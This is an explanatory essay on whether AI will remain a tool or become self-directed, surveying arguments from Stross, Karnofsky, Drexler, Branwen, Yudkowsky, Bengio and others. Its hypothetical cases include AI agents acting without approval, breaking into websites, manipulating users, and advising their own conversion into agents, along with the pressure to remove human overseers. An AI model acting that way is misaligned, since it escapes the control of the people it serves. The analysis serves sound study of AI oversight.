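# Self-optimizing tools or human-like agents: will near-term AI direct itself and think as people do?

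## The claim and the terms it uses

In December 2017 the science-fiction novelist Charles Stross told an audience in Leipzig that artificial intelligence (AI) was producing tools that improve themselves and that nobody really understands, and was not about to produce machines that think like people and choose their own aims. People who build, study and regulate AI were already arguing about this, and they still are. If AI remains a tool, whoever operates it is responsible for what it does. If AI systems come to pursue aims of their own, somebody has to find out what those aims are and whether anyone can change them. Whether such systems would also think as people do is a separate question, though people often raise the two together.

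Stross was speaking at the 34th Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly meeting of hackers, about why the near future had become so hard to predict. Before his main theme, he briefly dismissed the singularity, the idea that self-improving AI will soon transform human life, perhaps with people copying their minds into computers. He had written novels about the idea and thought it was a religion in disguise.

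In his 2018 talk *dude you broke the future*, Stross said he did not see much evidence that "human-like, self-directed artificial intelligences" were coming any time soon, and he did not think there was a market for them. In the written text, he claimed that "nobody except some freaks in university cognitive science departments even want it". He joked to the audience that an AI with a mind like ours would do the equivalent of "sitting on the sofa, munching popcorn and watching the Super Bowl all day", and would not be much use to us. He said we were instead getting "self-optimizing tools that defy human comprehension", which were as different from human intelligence as a Boeing 737 is from a seagull, though both fly.

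Those few sentences contain five statements, and some could be true while others are false:

1. Human-like, self-directed AI is not near.
2. Almost nobody wants it.
3. What we are getting optimises itself.
4. It defies human comprehension.
5. It is unlike our intelligence.

Stross put no date on "any time soon", but elsewhere in the talk he treats the near future as about a decade, which would set the deadline at the end of 2027. An AI would have to both choose its own aims and think like a person to prove him wrong, so his prediction is safer than it sounds. Asking about each property separately is more informative.

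He spoke of "a fair bit of evidence" about who wants such a machine, but at the time he offered his listeners only the joke about the sofa. The joke reflects an argument he had already made in 2011, that a mind like ours has wishes of its own and a buyer who needs work done has no use for them.

"Self-optimizing" could mean that a system adjusts itself to raise a score that people have chosen, or that it redesigns itself. Defying comprehension could mean that nobody understands these systems yet, or that nobody ever will. Stross's comparison to an airliner is about how AI works, not how much it can do, since a 737 flies faster than any gull and carries more. A machine that beat people at every examination would not prove him wrong on that point.

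### How the systems work

Most of the systems now in dispute are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it multiplies by, and a large network has billions of them. The weights start at random, and a training program, not a person, adjusts them. *They're Made Out of Weights* (Leiter, 2026) presents this as a comic dialogue in which one speaker keeps supposing that the system must contain a language module, a reasoning unit or a database of facts, and the other keeps answering that there are only weights.

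A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network that learns from text to predict what comes next. It deals in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point in a text it assigns a probability to every token it knows. In pre-training, the first stage, the training program compares this forecast with the token that really followed. If the model had given that token the probability *p*, the program computes a penalty:

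penalty = −ln *p*

A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.61. The program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Engineers use the word "optimisation" for this kind of repeated adjustment towards a better score.

Pre-training yields a model that will continue any text, including rude or useless text. In the later stages, called post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour into something people can use. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a person or a program gives each attempt a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works better for some tasks than others. Alberto Romero, in an essay quoted in the reading list *August 2026 AI links*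 (2026), points out that code either compiles or doesn't and a mathematical solution is right or wrong, but there is no such clear signal for a good sentence. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called the chain of thought.

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To make it do things, engineers put it inside a scaffold, or harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model a memory, tools such as a web browser, and repeated turns. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a request, such as a search for flights. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the record and sends everything back. This loop repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished.

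Commentators disagree about whether the model or the harness is responsible for the result. The harness's loop supplies the persistence, but the model decides what to try next each time. The essay *No Malice In It, No Mind In It Either*, which *August 2026 AI links* also excerpts, is therefore half right when it describes the models as "autocomplete on steroids" and attributes the push towards a goal to the harness.

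### Acting without approval and choosing the aim

Some terms in this debate, such as "agent", have a narrow technical meaning and a much richer everyday one. The abstract of a paper on AI language, reproduced in *August 2026 AI links*, coins "glosslighting" for the use of such terms. A speaker can rely on the everyday meaning, then retreat to the technical one when somebody objects. Using a fixed example helps to prevent this.

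Tool AI is a system that supplies information, plans or products and leaves the decision to act to a person. For example, a simple travel assistant might list three ways of getting to Lisbon by Friday, with prices, and leave the traveller to choose and book one. It is Tool AI even if it is very good at finding fares.

A different version carries out the instruction "get me to Lisbon by Friday for under £300". It finds that the cheap flight has sold out, tries another airport, enters the card details and sends the ticket. This version is an agent because it takes a series of actions towards a goal and adjusts them to what happens. It is also autonomous, because no one approves each step. But the traveller chose Lisbon, Friday and the price limit, and an assistant like this could run unsupervised for a month and still have only the aims that someone else gave it.

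Now suppose nobody mentions a trip. The assistant has access to the traveller's calendar, outputs the conclusion that she is overworked, and books her a week by the sea. Here the system seems to have supplied the goal as well as the means, and a system that does so is called self-directed.

"Seems" is needed because the answer depends on how far back one traces the assistant's purposes. If the developer had instructed the assistant to look after its users' wellbeing, the holiday is only a means to an end that a person set. If no instruction from developer or user accounts for the holiday, the case for self-direction is much stronger. In a case between these two, a company might reward the assistant in training for completed bookings and end up with a system that pushes bookings on people who don't want them. No one intended that aim, but it is hard to say that the assistant chose it. Much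 of the argument about whether self-directed AI is near is about cases like this.

Later in the same talk, Stross described the paperclip maximiser, a standard thought experiment that shows the difference between autonomy and self-direction. It is an AI with the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It can improve itself in pursuit of that goal but cannot change the goal, so it ends up turning the metal of the solar system into paperclips. It is frighteningly autonomous but not at all self-directed. It would also seek metal and energy, but only because paperclips require them. Researchers call such an aim an instrumental goal, and they study these goals because the same few resources help with almost any goal.

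Stross brought up the maximiser to talk about companies, which he called very old, very slow AIs. He observed that corporations are artificial, that they "have goals, and operate in pursuit of these goals", and that they all share the underlying goal of bringing in revenue, whatever they make. Nobody would mistake a corporation for a human mind. By his own account, then, an artificial thing can pursue goals energetically without resembling a person, so showing that AI is unlike us would do little to show that it will stay a tool.

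### Three senses of "human-like"

A system may be like a person in manner, which has long been easy to achieve. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s, did little more than turn its users' typed remarks back into questions, and people still felt that somebody was there. LLMs are far better at imitating a human manner because they can produce a persona, a character with a consistent way of talking. Toohey (2026), in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*, summarises an example from the writer Ted Chiang. A model given the opening of a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan will write the dialogue, and no one supposes that either man is present. Chiang holds that if the characters are instead a helpful chatbot and a user, and a real person types the user's lines, the chatbot is just as fictional as Caesar was. His example shows that a friendly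 manner is poor evidence about what produces it, but leaves open what kind of process it takes to write a convincing Caesar.

A system may instead be like a person in the range of what it can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, whether or not it thinks as they do. People in the industry disagree about how far AI has come. According to an article on Medium, excerpted in *August 2026 AI links*, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia declared in March 2026 that AGI had arrived. In May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity only in the "foothills of the singularity", and in July Sam Altman of OpenAI said we were now in it.

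A system may also be like a person in the inner process by which it gets from a question to an answer. The comparison between the airliner and the seagull concerns this sense, which is the hardest to check because manner and ability are visible from outside and the process is not. The comparison is weak in one respect, since an LLM is trained on an immense amount of human writing, whereas engineers did not build the 737 from recordings of gulls. That training does not make an LLM's workings human, but it gives some reason to expect resemblances.

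### Stross's view in 2026

Stross has not changed his position. In *On the non-use of AI in my writing process*, a summer 2026 post quoted in *August 2026 AI links*, he sees no reason to credit LLMs with sentience. He calls them "word-association mechanisms with no embodiment" that cannot connect the text they manipulate with things in the world. He suggests that people think otherwise because humans evolved to look for intention behind what they notice. An ancestor who found lion droppings near an empty watering hole did well to assume lions were nearby, and the same habit leads readers to assume there is a mind behind fluent text.

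This claim is narrower than the one from 2017. A system without sentience, the capacity to feel, could still act for days without approval or drift towards goals that nobody gave it. The remark about embodiment bears more directly on whether machines think as we do, and there is a related view inside the industry. As Romero reads him, Hassabis doubts that language alone can be the basis of AGI and is betting on systems that simulate the physical world. But "no way" is too strong for 2026. Many models take in images as well as text, and an agent that runs a program and reads the error message has at least a limited connection to something outside its own words.

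Others hold a position close to Stross's for different reasons. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are primarily a cultural and social technology, a way for people to use what others have learned, rather than intelligent agents. Shalizi, writing as CRS (2025) in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, places LLMs in the tradition of writing and printing and calls them "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". Farrell (2026) shifts the emphasis in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*. He still denies that AI is an individual intelligence in the making, but he also rejects the view that it merely parrots what people have said, and describes it as a condensate of human culture that can act on the world.

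Events had given him reason for this. Shalizi and Farrell (2026) acknowledge in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* that AI agents have now solved major open problems in mathematics and broken into other people's websites. In software, people increasingly direct fleets of agents that write the code. If agents do all this by word association, the process is far more powerful than the phrase suggests.

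### What would count as evidence

None of those feats directly shows whether AI sets its own goals. An agent that breaks into a server to finish a task has shown autonomy and bad judgement about means, but a person may still have given it the task. Incident reports are therefore better evidence about acting without approval than about self-direction. Controlled tests can get closer, because researchers can choose exactly what goal a model receives and design the test so that they would notice if it pursued any other. Because self-directed systems may not exist yet, judging whether they are *near* also requires theory about what a useful machine needs and whether training for long, difficult tasks tends to give it goals that no one specified.

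Other evidence of demand comes from developers' stated goals, usage records, surveys and sales. This evidence needs to be sorted by what the customer wanted. A firm that pays for a coding agent wants work done without supervision, and someone who subscribes to a companion chatbot wants a human manner. Neither purchase shows demand for a machine with its own goals.

To tell whether a system optimises itself, one has to know who chooses the score used in training, what changes the weights, and whether the weights still change once the system is in use. Comprehension is studied in interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A good explanation should let researchers predict what a model will do on a new input, or change its behaviour by altering the part they think is responsible.

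The same research bears on whether machine thinking resembles ours, and so do laboratory studies that give people and models the same problems. In those studies the mistakes matter more than the scores, because a person and a model can get the same score by quite different methods. To tell the methods apart, researchers can look at the wrong answers, then change the problem slightly and see who does worse.

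## Theoretical arguments that useful AI will remain a tool

Six years before the Leipzig talk, Stross explained in *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011) why he doubted that anyone would build a human-like machine. Other writers have reached similar conclusions through different arguments. Some predict that AI will stay a tool, some only recommend keeping it one, and a few do both. A boom in agents would count against the prediction but not the recommendation, because many people could be making the same mistake.

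### What buyers want from a machine

Only one of the essay's three arguments is about AI. (The others concern copying minds into computers and the idea that we already live in a simulation.) It goes roughly like this:

1. Human intelligence grew out of human bodies, and it lasted because it helped our ancestors survive.
2. People who pay for a machine want work out of it, and what helps a primate survive is mostly no use for that.
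3. Builders will therefore probably leave out the inconvenient parts of a human mind, such as sleep, laziness, unstable emotions and motives of its own.
4. So AI equivalent to a human is unlikely, and so is superintelligent AI, because the way to it leads through human-equivalent AI.

Stross added an ethical obstacle. Switching off a conscious program may be murder, and he thought societies might restrict research on borderline cases as tightly as they restrict research on human embryos. He also did not want to be "sued for maintenance by an abandoned software development project". He offered all this as a guess about what was likely and said he could not prove a runaway AI impossible.

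He instead expected something odder than a tool. Borrowing an idea from the novelist Karl Schroeder, he suggested that consciousness is a way of modelling a body's internal states, and that designers might be able to make an AI's consciousness model someone else's states. Such an AI would treat its owner's needs as its own and have "no internal sense of self to compete with our requirements". It might harm its owner by accident, but it would have no more reason to attack its owner than people have to attack themselves.

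Stross argued against machines with aims of their own, but his argument is compatible with machines that act unsupervised all day. Such a machine would be autonomous, so it would not be Tool AI.

The economist Robin Hanson had just published his own doubts about runaway AI, but in his Overcoming Bias post *Stross on Singularity* he called the essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He thought most serious believers in the singularity would agree that designers would make AI attentive to our needs and leave out human failings. But he argued that we can infer little from AI's differences from people about when it will arrive, how fast it will improve or whether the growth will be concentrated in one place.

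Hanson is right that the conclusion doesn't follow. At most, Stross shows that nobody will order a copy of a human mind. To rule out superintelligence, he has to assume that copying a human mind is a necessary step towards it. In a comment that one of Hanson's readers quoted, Stross conceded that he was not convinced the singularity would never happen, and said he was mainly tired of fans demanding to know the date.

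Commenters on Stross's essay raised a harder problem, that it may be impossible to build the abilities we want without also building unwanted consciousness and will. Their examples were understanding language, taking hints, driving a car and playing chess. Commenters soon pointed out that machines had already done half of these without consciousness. Machines have since made great progress on the rest, which supports Stross's view. But none of the four is a job that lasts for weeks, where some kind of will might be more useful.

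The idea that developers will leave out unwanted traits has also become less convincing. Hanson wrote of "hand-coded" AI, and Stross likewise imagined builders choosing what to include, but the developers of an LLM find out which traits it has only after training. Customers can still refuse to buy a car that argues about the destination, but this market pressure removes only traits that they notice and dislike. A travel assistant that has started pushing bookings might sell very well.

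### What aircraft and birds have in common

Stross's comparison between AI and an airliner has a long history. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected to the ambition of building a machine that could pass for a person, and compared it with early attempts to fly by copying birds. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, used the comparison in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He wrote that propellers on a fixed wing were a way of flying unknown in nature, and he expected engineers to invent ways of thinking that were just as new. Hayes and Ford were recommending a direction for research rather than making a prediction. Kelly did predict a variety of alien minds, but these need not be passive.

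The analogy between aircraft and birds is sound as an argument about mechanism. Aircraft fly without flapping their wings as birds do, so a machine might do the work of human thought without working the way human thought does. One example is enough, because the conclusion is only that another mechanism is possible.

The machine could still have goals. A heat-seeking missile doesn't fly like a falcon and is never hungry, but it follows a target that turns.

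A defender of the analogy can reply that goals, like feathers, are an accident of evolution. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the fullest version of this reply. It lists continuous existence, self-modification (such as learning from experience) and action in the world as necessary for evolved intelligence, because animals that lack them die out, but optional for engineered intelligence. Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *Book Review*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but people built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines.

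Even if goals are optional, however, engineers who find it useful for a system to pursue ends in the world can build one that does. It is also unclear whether intelligence can do without goals, as aircraft do without feathers, or needs them as heavier-than-air flight needs lift. We understand aerodynamics well enough to know which features flight requires, but nobody has an equally good theory of intelligence.

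### Plans that wait for a person

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to show how a very capable planner could work without goals. In May 2011 he debated this with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who feared that advanced AI might kill everyone. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the edited record of their exchange, Karnofsky sketched a two-line program. The first line computes a prediction from data and a hypothetical action, and the second prints it. He thought that if the prediction function were as good as human judgement and ran on better hardware with more data, the program would already seem to be AGI, but it would only print predictions.

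A year later Karnofsky used the idea to criticise the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on making superintelligent agents friendly. His example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each one on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the result can change the settings and try again, and the program has nothing to gain by tricking her. Put generally, a tool and an agent begin with the same calculation:

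*A* = the action that would maximise *P*, given the data *D*

*P* is whatever the user wants more of. The tool then displays the action *A*, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, whereas the agent carries out *A*. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose to display *A* wherever they can separate the calculation from what comes after it, and that nearly all existing software allowed this. The tool he described differs from an agent confined to answering questions because it has no wants that need restraining.

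An example in *Tools versus agents* shows why he thought the difference mattered so much. An AI asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. If killing everyone scores higher, an agent carries it out, whereas a person reading a tool's list of plans would reject it.

Karnofsky was predicting as well as recommending. He thought the tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work" and would be far safer than an agent. He was less confident in an underlying premise, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any.

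He answered several objections. Some people had told him that AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program would inevitably be an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. Others thought a system would have to act to gather data. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more. He accepted that teams racing for power might choose to build agents anyway, but thought the remedy was security against those teams.

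Tallinn had already pointed out that a trivial "master" program could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do and then doing it. He imagined one that keeps asking which packets of data to send over the internet in order to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you connect the car to it, which was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

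This answer was fair in 2011 but is now the least convincing part of the exchange. The scaffold around a modern language model is a master program in Tallinn's sense, and many reasonable people pay to use one.

In the comments on Karnofsky's post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a systems administrator described the temptation to turn tools into agents. Once a script answered a question reliably, the administrator would give it the power to act with as little human input as possible. In this account, tools become agents because people get tired of approving the same thing every day, without anyone setting out to build an agent. The administrator called going from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression" in this line of work, but said that doing it without making a mess had taken long experience and many errors, and that there were still surprises.

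Karnofsky later changed his mind about part of this. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (about 2016), he wrote that reinforcement learning might make it much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He had also assumed that people would usually be able to see how a program reached its answer, but modern training methods made this extremely hard. He still saw some potential in tools, but thought it more likely than before that the approach would turn out to be infeasible.

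In 2023 a commenter in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* judged both camps "fairly wrong", because AI had become much more general than Karnofsky's side expected but was still "extremely non-agentic". The claim about agency is now out of date. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had doubted from the start that calling a system a tool made it much easier to design safely, and Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools tended to become agents.

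### One job, many services

Karnofsky's tool is a single system with a display. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed using many systems instead. *Reframing Superintelligence* starts from the premise that people want services from AI, meaning tasks that somebody needs done. Systems that each have a bounded task can provide these services, and they can also take on the task of developing new ones. A growing collection of services could therefore cover everything a general agent might do for us. If so, a single agent with open-ended aims would be harder to build, more dangerous and no more useful.

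Drexler's main worked example is engineering design. Suppose that a hospital wants a drone to carry blood samples between two sites. On his scheme, the work would divide up roughly as follows:

1. A conversational service turns the hospital's words and sketches into an informal description of what it wants.
2. Another service turns the description into technical specifications, such as range, payload, noise and cost, and goes back to the hospital where something is unclear.
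3. A generator proposes designs, a simulator tests them, and a scoring service rates them against the specifications. This repeats many times, and a library keeps good partial designs for later jobs.
4. Screening services check the surviving designs and compare them with competing ones, and the hospital decides which to build.
5. Experience with the finished drones goes back to the developers of the design services, who improve the next version.

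None of these components has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. The generator, for example, would not score better by acquiring a factory. Developers also tune each component for speed and economy, so any work outside its task shows up as waste. Drexler argues that a single general agent would be no simpler, because it would have to do the same things inside a black box. Human engineers have general intelligence and still divide design work in much the same way.

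Drexler responds similarly to a more alarming case from Nate Soares, who imagined a superintelligent system that, when told to cure cancer, might steal resources and kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler observes that medical research consists of many jobs, including laboratory work, modelling, allocating money, running trials and treating patients, and that the law already requires human oversight of several of them. He finds it hard to imagine developers handing all of them to one generic system as a single task.

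Drexler accepted that AI would take direct control in missile defence and high-frequency trading, where whoever waits for a human loses. But strategic decisions usually allow time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. He also expected senior people to hold on to their authority.

This makes a lot depend on the quality of human choice. One of the commenters on Karnofsky's post had pointed out that a person who follows a big, complicated plan without understanding it is not providing much of a check. A capable adviser might also learn to talk its client into things. Drexler's answer to the problem of persuasion depends on how developers score the advice. Suppose, for simplicity, that advice achieves nothing unless the client accepts it. An adviser that developers optimise for results will then maximise

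probability that the client accepts × value if the client acts on it

and it can raise this product by making mediocre advice more persuasive. Drexler would have developers score the adviser on the second term alone, the value if the client acts on it. Persuasion then earns nothing. He concedes that competition may favour appealing advice anyway, just as news stories that maximise attention are often false. Nor does this way of scoring help a client who cannot follow the plan.

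Alexander liked the book but had several doubts. Some jobs offer few past examples to learn from. Someone planning a defence against nuclear attack, for instance, must rely on common sense, which people pick up from thousands of unrelated activities. Drexler accepts that such work needs broad knowledge, but holds that a system with broad knowledge can still provide a single service. Alexander also wondered whether the easiest way to train a broad reasoner would be to let it practise in simulated worlds, as the program AlphaGo practised Go against itself, and whether that would produce drives like those evolution gave us. He was also unsure how far thinking can be separated from acting, since choosing which book to read next, or whom to ask for advice, is already a small action in pursuit of a goal.

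Alexander's most practical doubt was about competition. A system that hands its plans to a person will get less done than one that carries them out itself, so he expected pressure to build systems that act. He noted that Drexler disagreed, but said he did not understand why. The drone example tends to support Alexander, because each time the hospital has to read and approve something takes time, and a rival that skips some of these approvals will finish sooner.

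Drexler reviewed his own forecasts in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023). He had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single general technology turned out to translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This significantly but not decisively weakened his argument that a general agent would be too complicated to be attractive. He now thought the development of general agents "seems likely". He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful single agents were more valuable than equally capable teams of task-focused ones, and he attributed part of their appeal to institutional inertia and bragging rights.

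In 2019 Drexler said that the services model both described AI development and prescribed a course for it. The description has held up less well than the prescription, much as Karnofsky's did. It still partly holds, because Drexler always counted task-focused agents as services. A coding agent that works unsupervised for an afternoon on an assigned job fits his model well enough. He thought nobody would need systems with broad, open-ended aims.

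### Versions since 2025

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more historical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They mean the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They count even major technologies such as electricity as normal. Their main premise is that a new method has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to rearrange themselves around it. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Where mistakes have serious consequences, firms and regulators also want evidence of reliability before they let a machine act. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that change will be slow enough for people to stay in control, using familiar methods such as audits, monitoring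 and limits on what a system may access.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "tool" in a looser sense than Karnofsky. For them, a system can act without approval and still be a tool, provided that people can restrict it and shut it off. This makes their prediction harder to refute with examples of agents at work. The strongest objection is that slow adoption in the wider economy doesn't constrain AI companies. An AI company can use its newest agents for its own research long before hospitals have reorganized to use them, and it can take risks that a hospital's regulator would forbid. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that firms have commercial reasons not to build a system nobody controls, because it would be a poor product. Like Stross's argument about buyers, this applies only to faults that buyers can notice.

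Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans mainly offer a classification. They regard large models as a cultural and social technology, like libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use knowledge that no single person has. Nobody takes a library for an intelligent agent, and if LLMs are the same kind of thing, it is a mistake to ask when they will become minds. But a bureaucracy, unlike a library, acts on people, sometimes in ways that none of its staff intended. A social technology can pursue goals, as Stross's corporations do.

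Judah Goldfeder and colleagues revived the argument for specialisation in February 2026. They doubt that even human intelligence is truly general, and they think the field should stop aiming at AGI and instead aim at systems that can learn to beat people at particular important tasks, including tasks that people cannot do at all. Like Drexler's, this is a recommendation about what to build. One difficulty for it is that developers got many special skills by training one general model first, which Drexler said in 2023 had surprised him. The missile example also shows that we can infer little about a system's goals from the fact that it is specialised.

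Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, recommends building AI as a tool because he expects companies to build agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, notes that the leading companies are trying to build general agents and proposes a "Scientist AI" as a safer course. One part of the system would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. The system would have no goals in the world and would be designed only to explain and predict. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it.

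The proposal is close to Karnofsky's two-line program, and Tallinn's objection applies fully to it. Someone could repeatedly ask the Scientist AI which action would be most likely to bring about some result, and connect the answers to a machine that carries them out. Bengio's group wants to use the same predictive ability as a safeguard. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the estimate exceeds a set limit. This would work only if the Scientist AI's predictions were accurate about agents at least as capable as itself, and if the people running those agents agreed to install the safeguard.

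## Theoretical arguments that tools turn into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen gives the best-known explanation of why companies would build the agents that Bengio expects. Branwen argues that people who can choose between tools and agents will choose agents, partly because agents get more done and partly because they will be more intelligent.

### The cost of waiting for approval

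Suppose that an airline uses an AI system to rebook passengers after a storm, and that the job takes 1,000 actions of one second each. Working alone, the system finishes in about 17 minutes. If an employee spends 30 seconds approving each action, the job takes

1,000 × (1 + 30) = 31,000 seconds

which is about 8.6 hours, assuming she never stops for lunch.

Even if every machine action were instantaneous, the job would still take 30,000 seconds, so the airline would save only 17 minutes. Branwen relies here on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took. His own example is a trading algorithm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. While the overseer stays, improving the algorithm can at most double the firm's trading speed. As the algorithm improves, the firm gains more by removing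 the overseer.

Sometimes the person also makes the results worse. In "advanced chess", people team up with chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters won by choosing among the program's suggestions. According to Branwen, from about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

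This half of the argument is strong, but it doesn't show that people will no longer be involved. The employee could approve the actions in batches of 50. At 30 seconds a batch, this would add only ten minutes, for a total of about 27, though she would look at each action much less closely. A sensible airline might let most bookings through and have her check only the expensive ones. Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing at once may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

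Yudkowsky pointed out in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky's case for tools that much software already acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix automatically, but the programs people notice are the ones that show them options.

Branwen even doubts that Google Maps, Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool, is one. Google has commercial reasons to increase its use, and presumably runs constant experiments on its users to do so. Drivers follow the directions, which changes the traffic, and the program then measures the new traffic. YouTube is a clearer case, because its engineers replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning to account for each recommendation's later effects. The work's lead author called it the "largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years" and said, "We can really lead the users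 toward a different state". Viewers still approve each step by choosing whether to click, but the system as a whole steers them towards a target that Google chose.

### Choosing what to learn from

Branwen's second argument is that agents will be better even at answering questions, because a learner that can choose its own data needs much less of it.

A toy example shows how large the difference can be. A chemist wants to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If she tests doses at random, she will need roughly 1,000 tests. If she instead tests the midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half still contains the threshold, and so on, ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. For a permitted error of *ε*:

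tests chosen at random: about 1/*ε*

tests chosen one at a time: about log₂(1/*ε*)

Branwen cites theoretical results of this form and extends the idea to other choices, such as how long to compute on a hard problem, how to design the next network and which experiments to run. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from a collection of human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly because it reached positions that never came up in those games. A robot arm learning to grip objects is a starker example. Random movements almost never grip anything, so a fixed record of them contains almost no successes to learn from, but a system that tries its best guess and improves on it can learn to grip.

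Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can do whatever a tool can, since it can always refrain from acting. He concedes that this assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when to refrain, and that agents may be harder to build and take far more computation to train.

A bigger weakness is that he defines actions too broadly. He includes a network's internal choice of which words in a sentence to focus on, but a program that makes such choices is still Tool AI if it only prints an answer for a person to use. Ordering a laboratory experiment is an action in the world, but a tool could recommend the experiment and let a scientist order it. The objection to that arrangement is the delay, so for experiments the second half of the argument depends on the first.

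Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, made a different objection in 2023. He agreed that agents are useful and that people would build them, but he doubted that their intelligence would come from acting. Training a large model takes an enormous number of small adjustments, and waiting for the outcome of a real action before each one would take too long. Learning to predict existing text, known as pre-training, is much faster. He estimated that pre-training took about 99.9 per cent of the computation behind GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, and that comparatively little further work made it useful to talk to. He called the pre-trained model an "intelligence forklift" because it supplies most of the intelligence for any agent someone builds on it.

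The development of LLMs up to that point supports Barak. The commenter in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* who judged both camps wrong had expected such general ability to require agency, and was surprised that it hadn't. This counts against the strong form of Branwen's second reason, but it gives little reason to hope that AI will stay a tool. If a model is already intelligent without agency, developers need to add little to turn it into an agent. Barak's estimate also describes a model that got nearly all its training from prediction, and it becomes less relevant as developers spend more computation on reinforcement learning.

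### When the best plan includes the planner

Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky was mainly about planning. He argued that describing a planning tool as a program that considers actions and displays the best one left out most of the work and danger involved. He didn't say that such a tool was impossible, or that it would certainly become an agent.

Karnofsky's sketch had a loop that went through all possible actions, which no real program could do for a hard problem. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People did this by developing new mathematics and writing new programs. A planner that could beat humanity at such problems would have to do the same, so it would be doing research and writing code before anyone saw a plan.

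The program would then have to explain its plan. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could justify a move only with a search tree of billions of possible sequences. If users insist on plans they can understand, the program has to model what they will believe, and this creates new ways to go wrong. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program displays a message that he will soon die whatever he does, because it predicts that he will believe this and kill himself. The disease would then be gone at no cost, even though the program had only displayed text.

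One reader complained that Yudkowsky had found danger in a small part of a vast range of possible tools and had given no reason to ignore the rest. The complaint is fair in that Yudkowsky hadn't shown that tools turn into agents, but his main conclusion was only that judging such designs takes specialists.

Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, came closer to showing it in *Tools want to become agents*. His argument is short:

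1. Someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources she has.
2. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be cleverer than anything else she owns.
3. So for almost any goal, the best plan will be some version of "turn me into an agent AI with that goal".

Suppose a traveller asks the travel assistant for the cheapest way to get to Lisbon when fares are changing by the minute. The best plan might be for her to hand over her card details and let the assistant buy a ticket the moment the price drops. This is good advice, and the assistant doesn't need any wish for freedom to give it. Armstrong added that a plan might have the same effect less openly, for example by arranging things so that people consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

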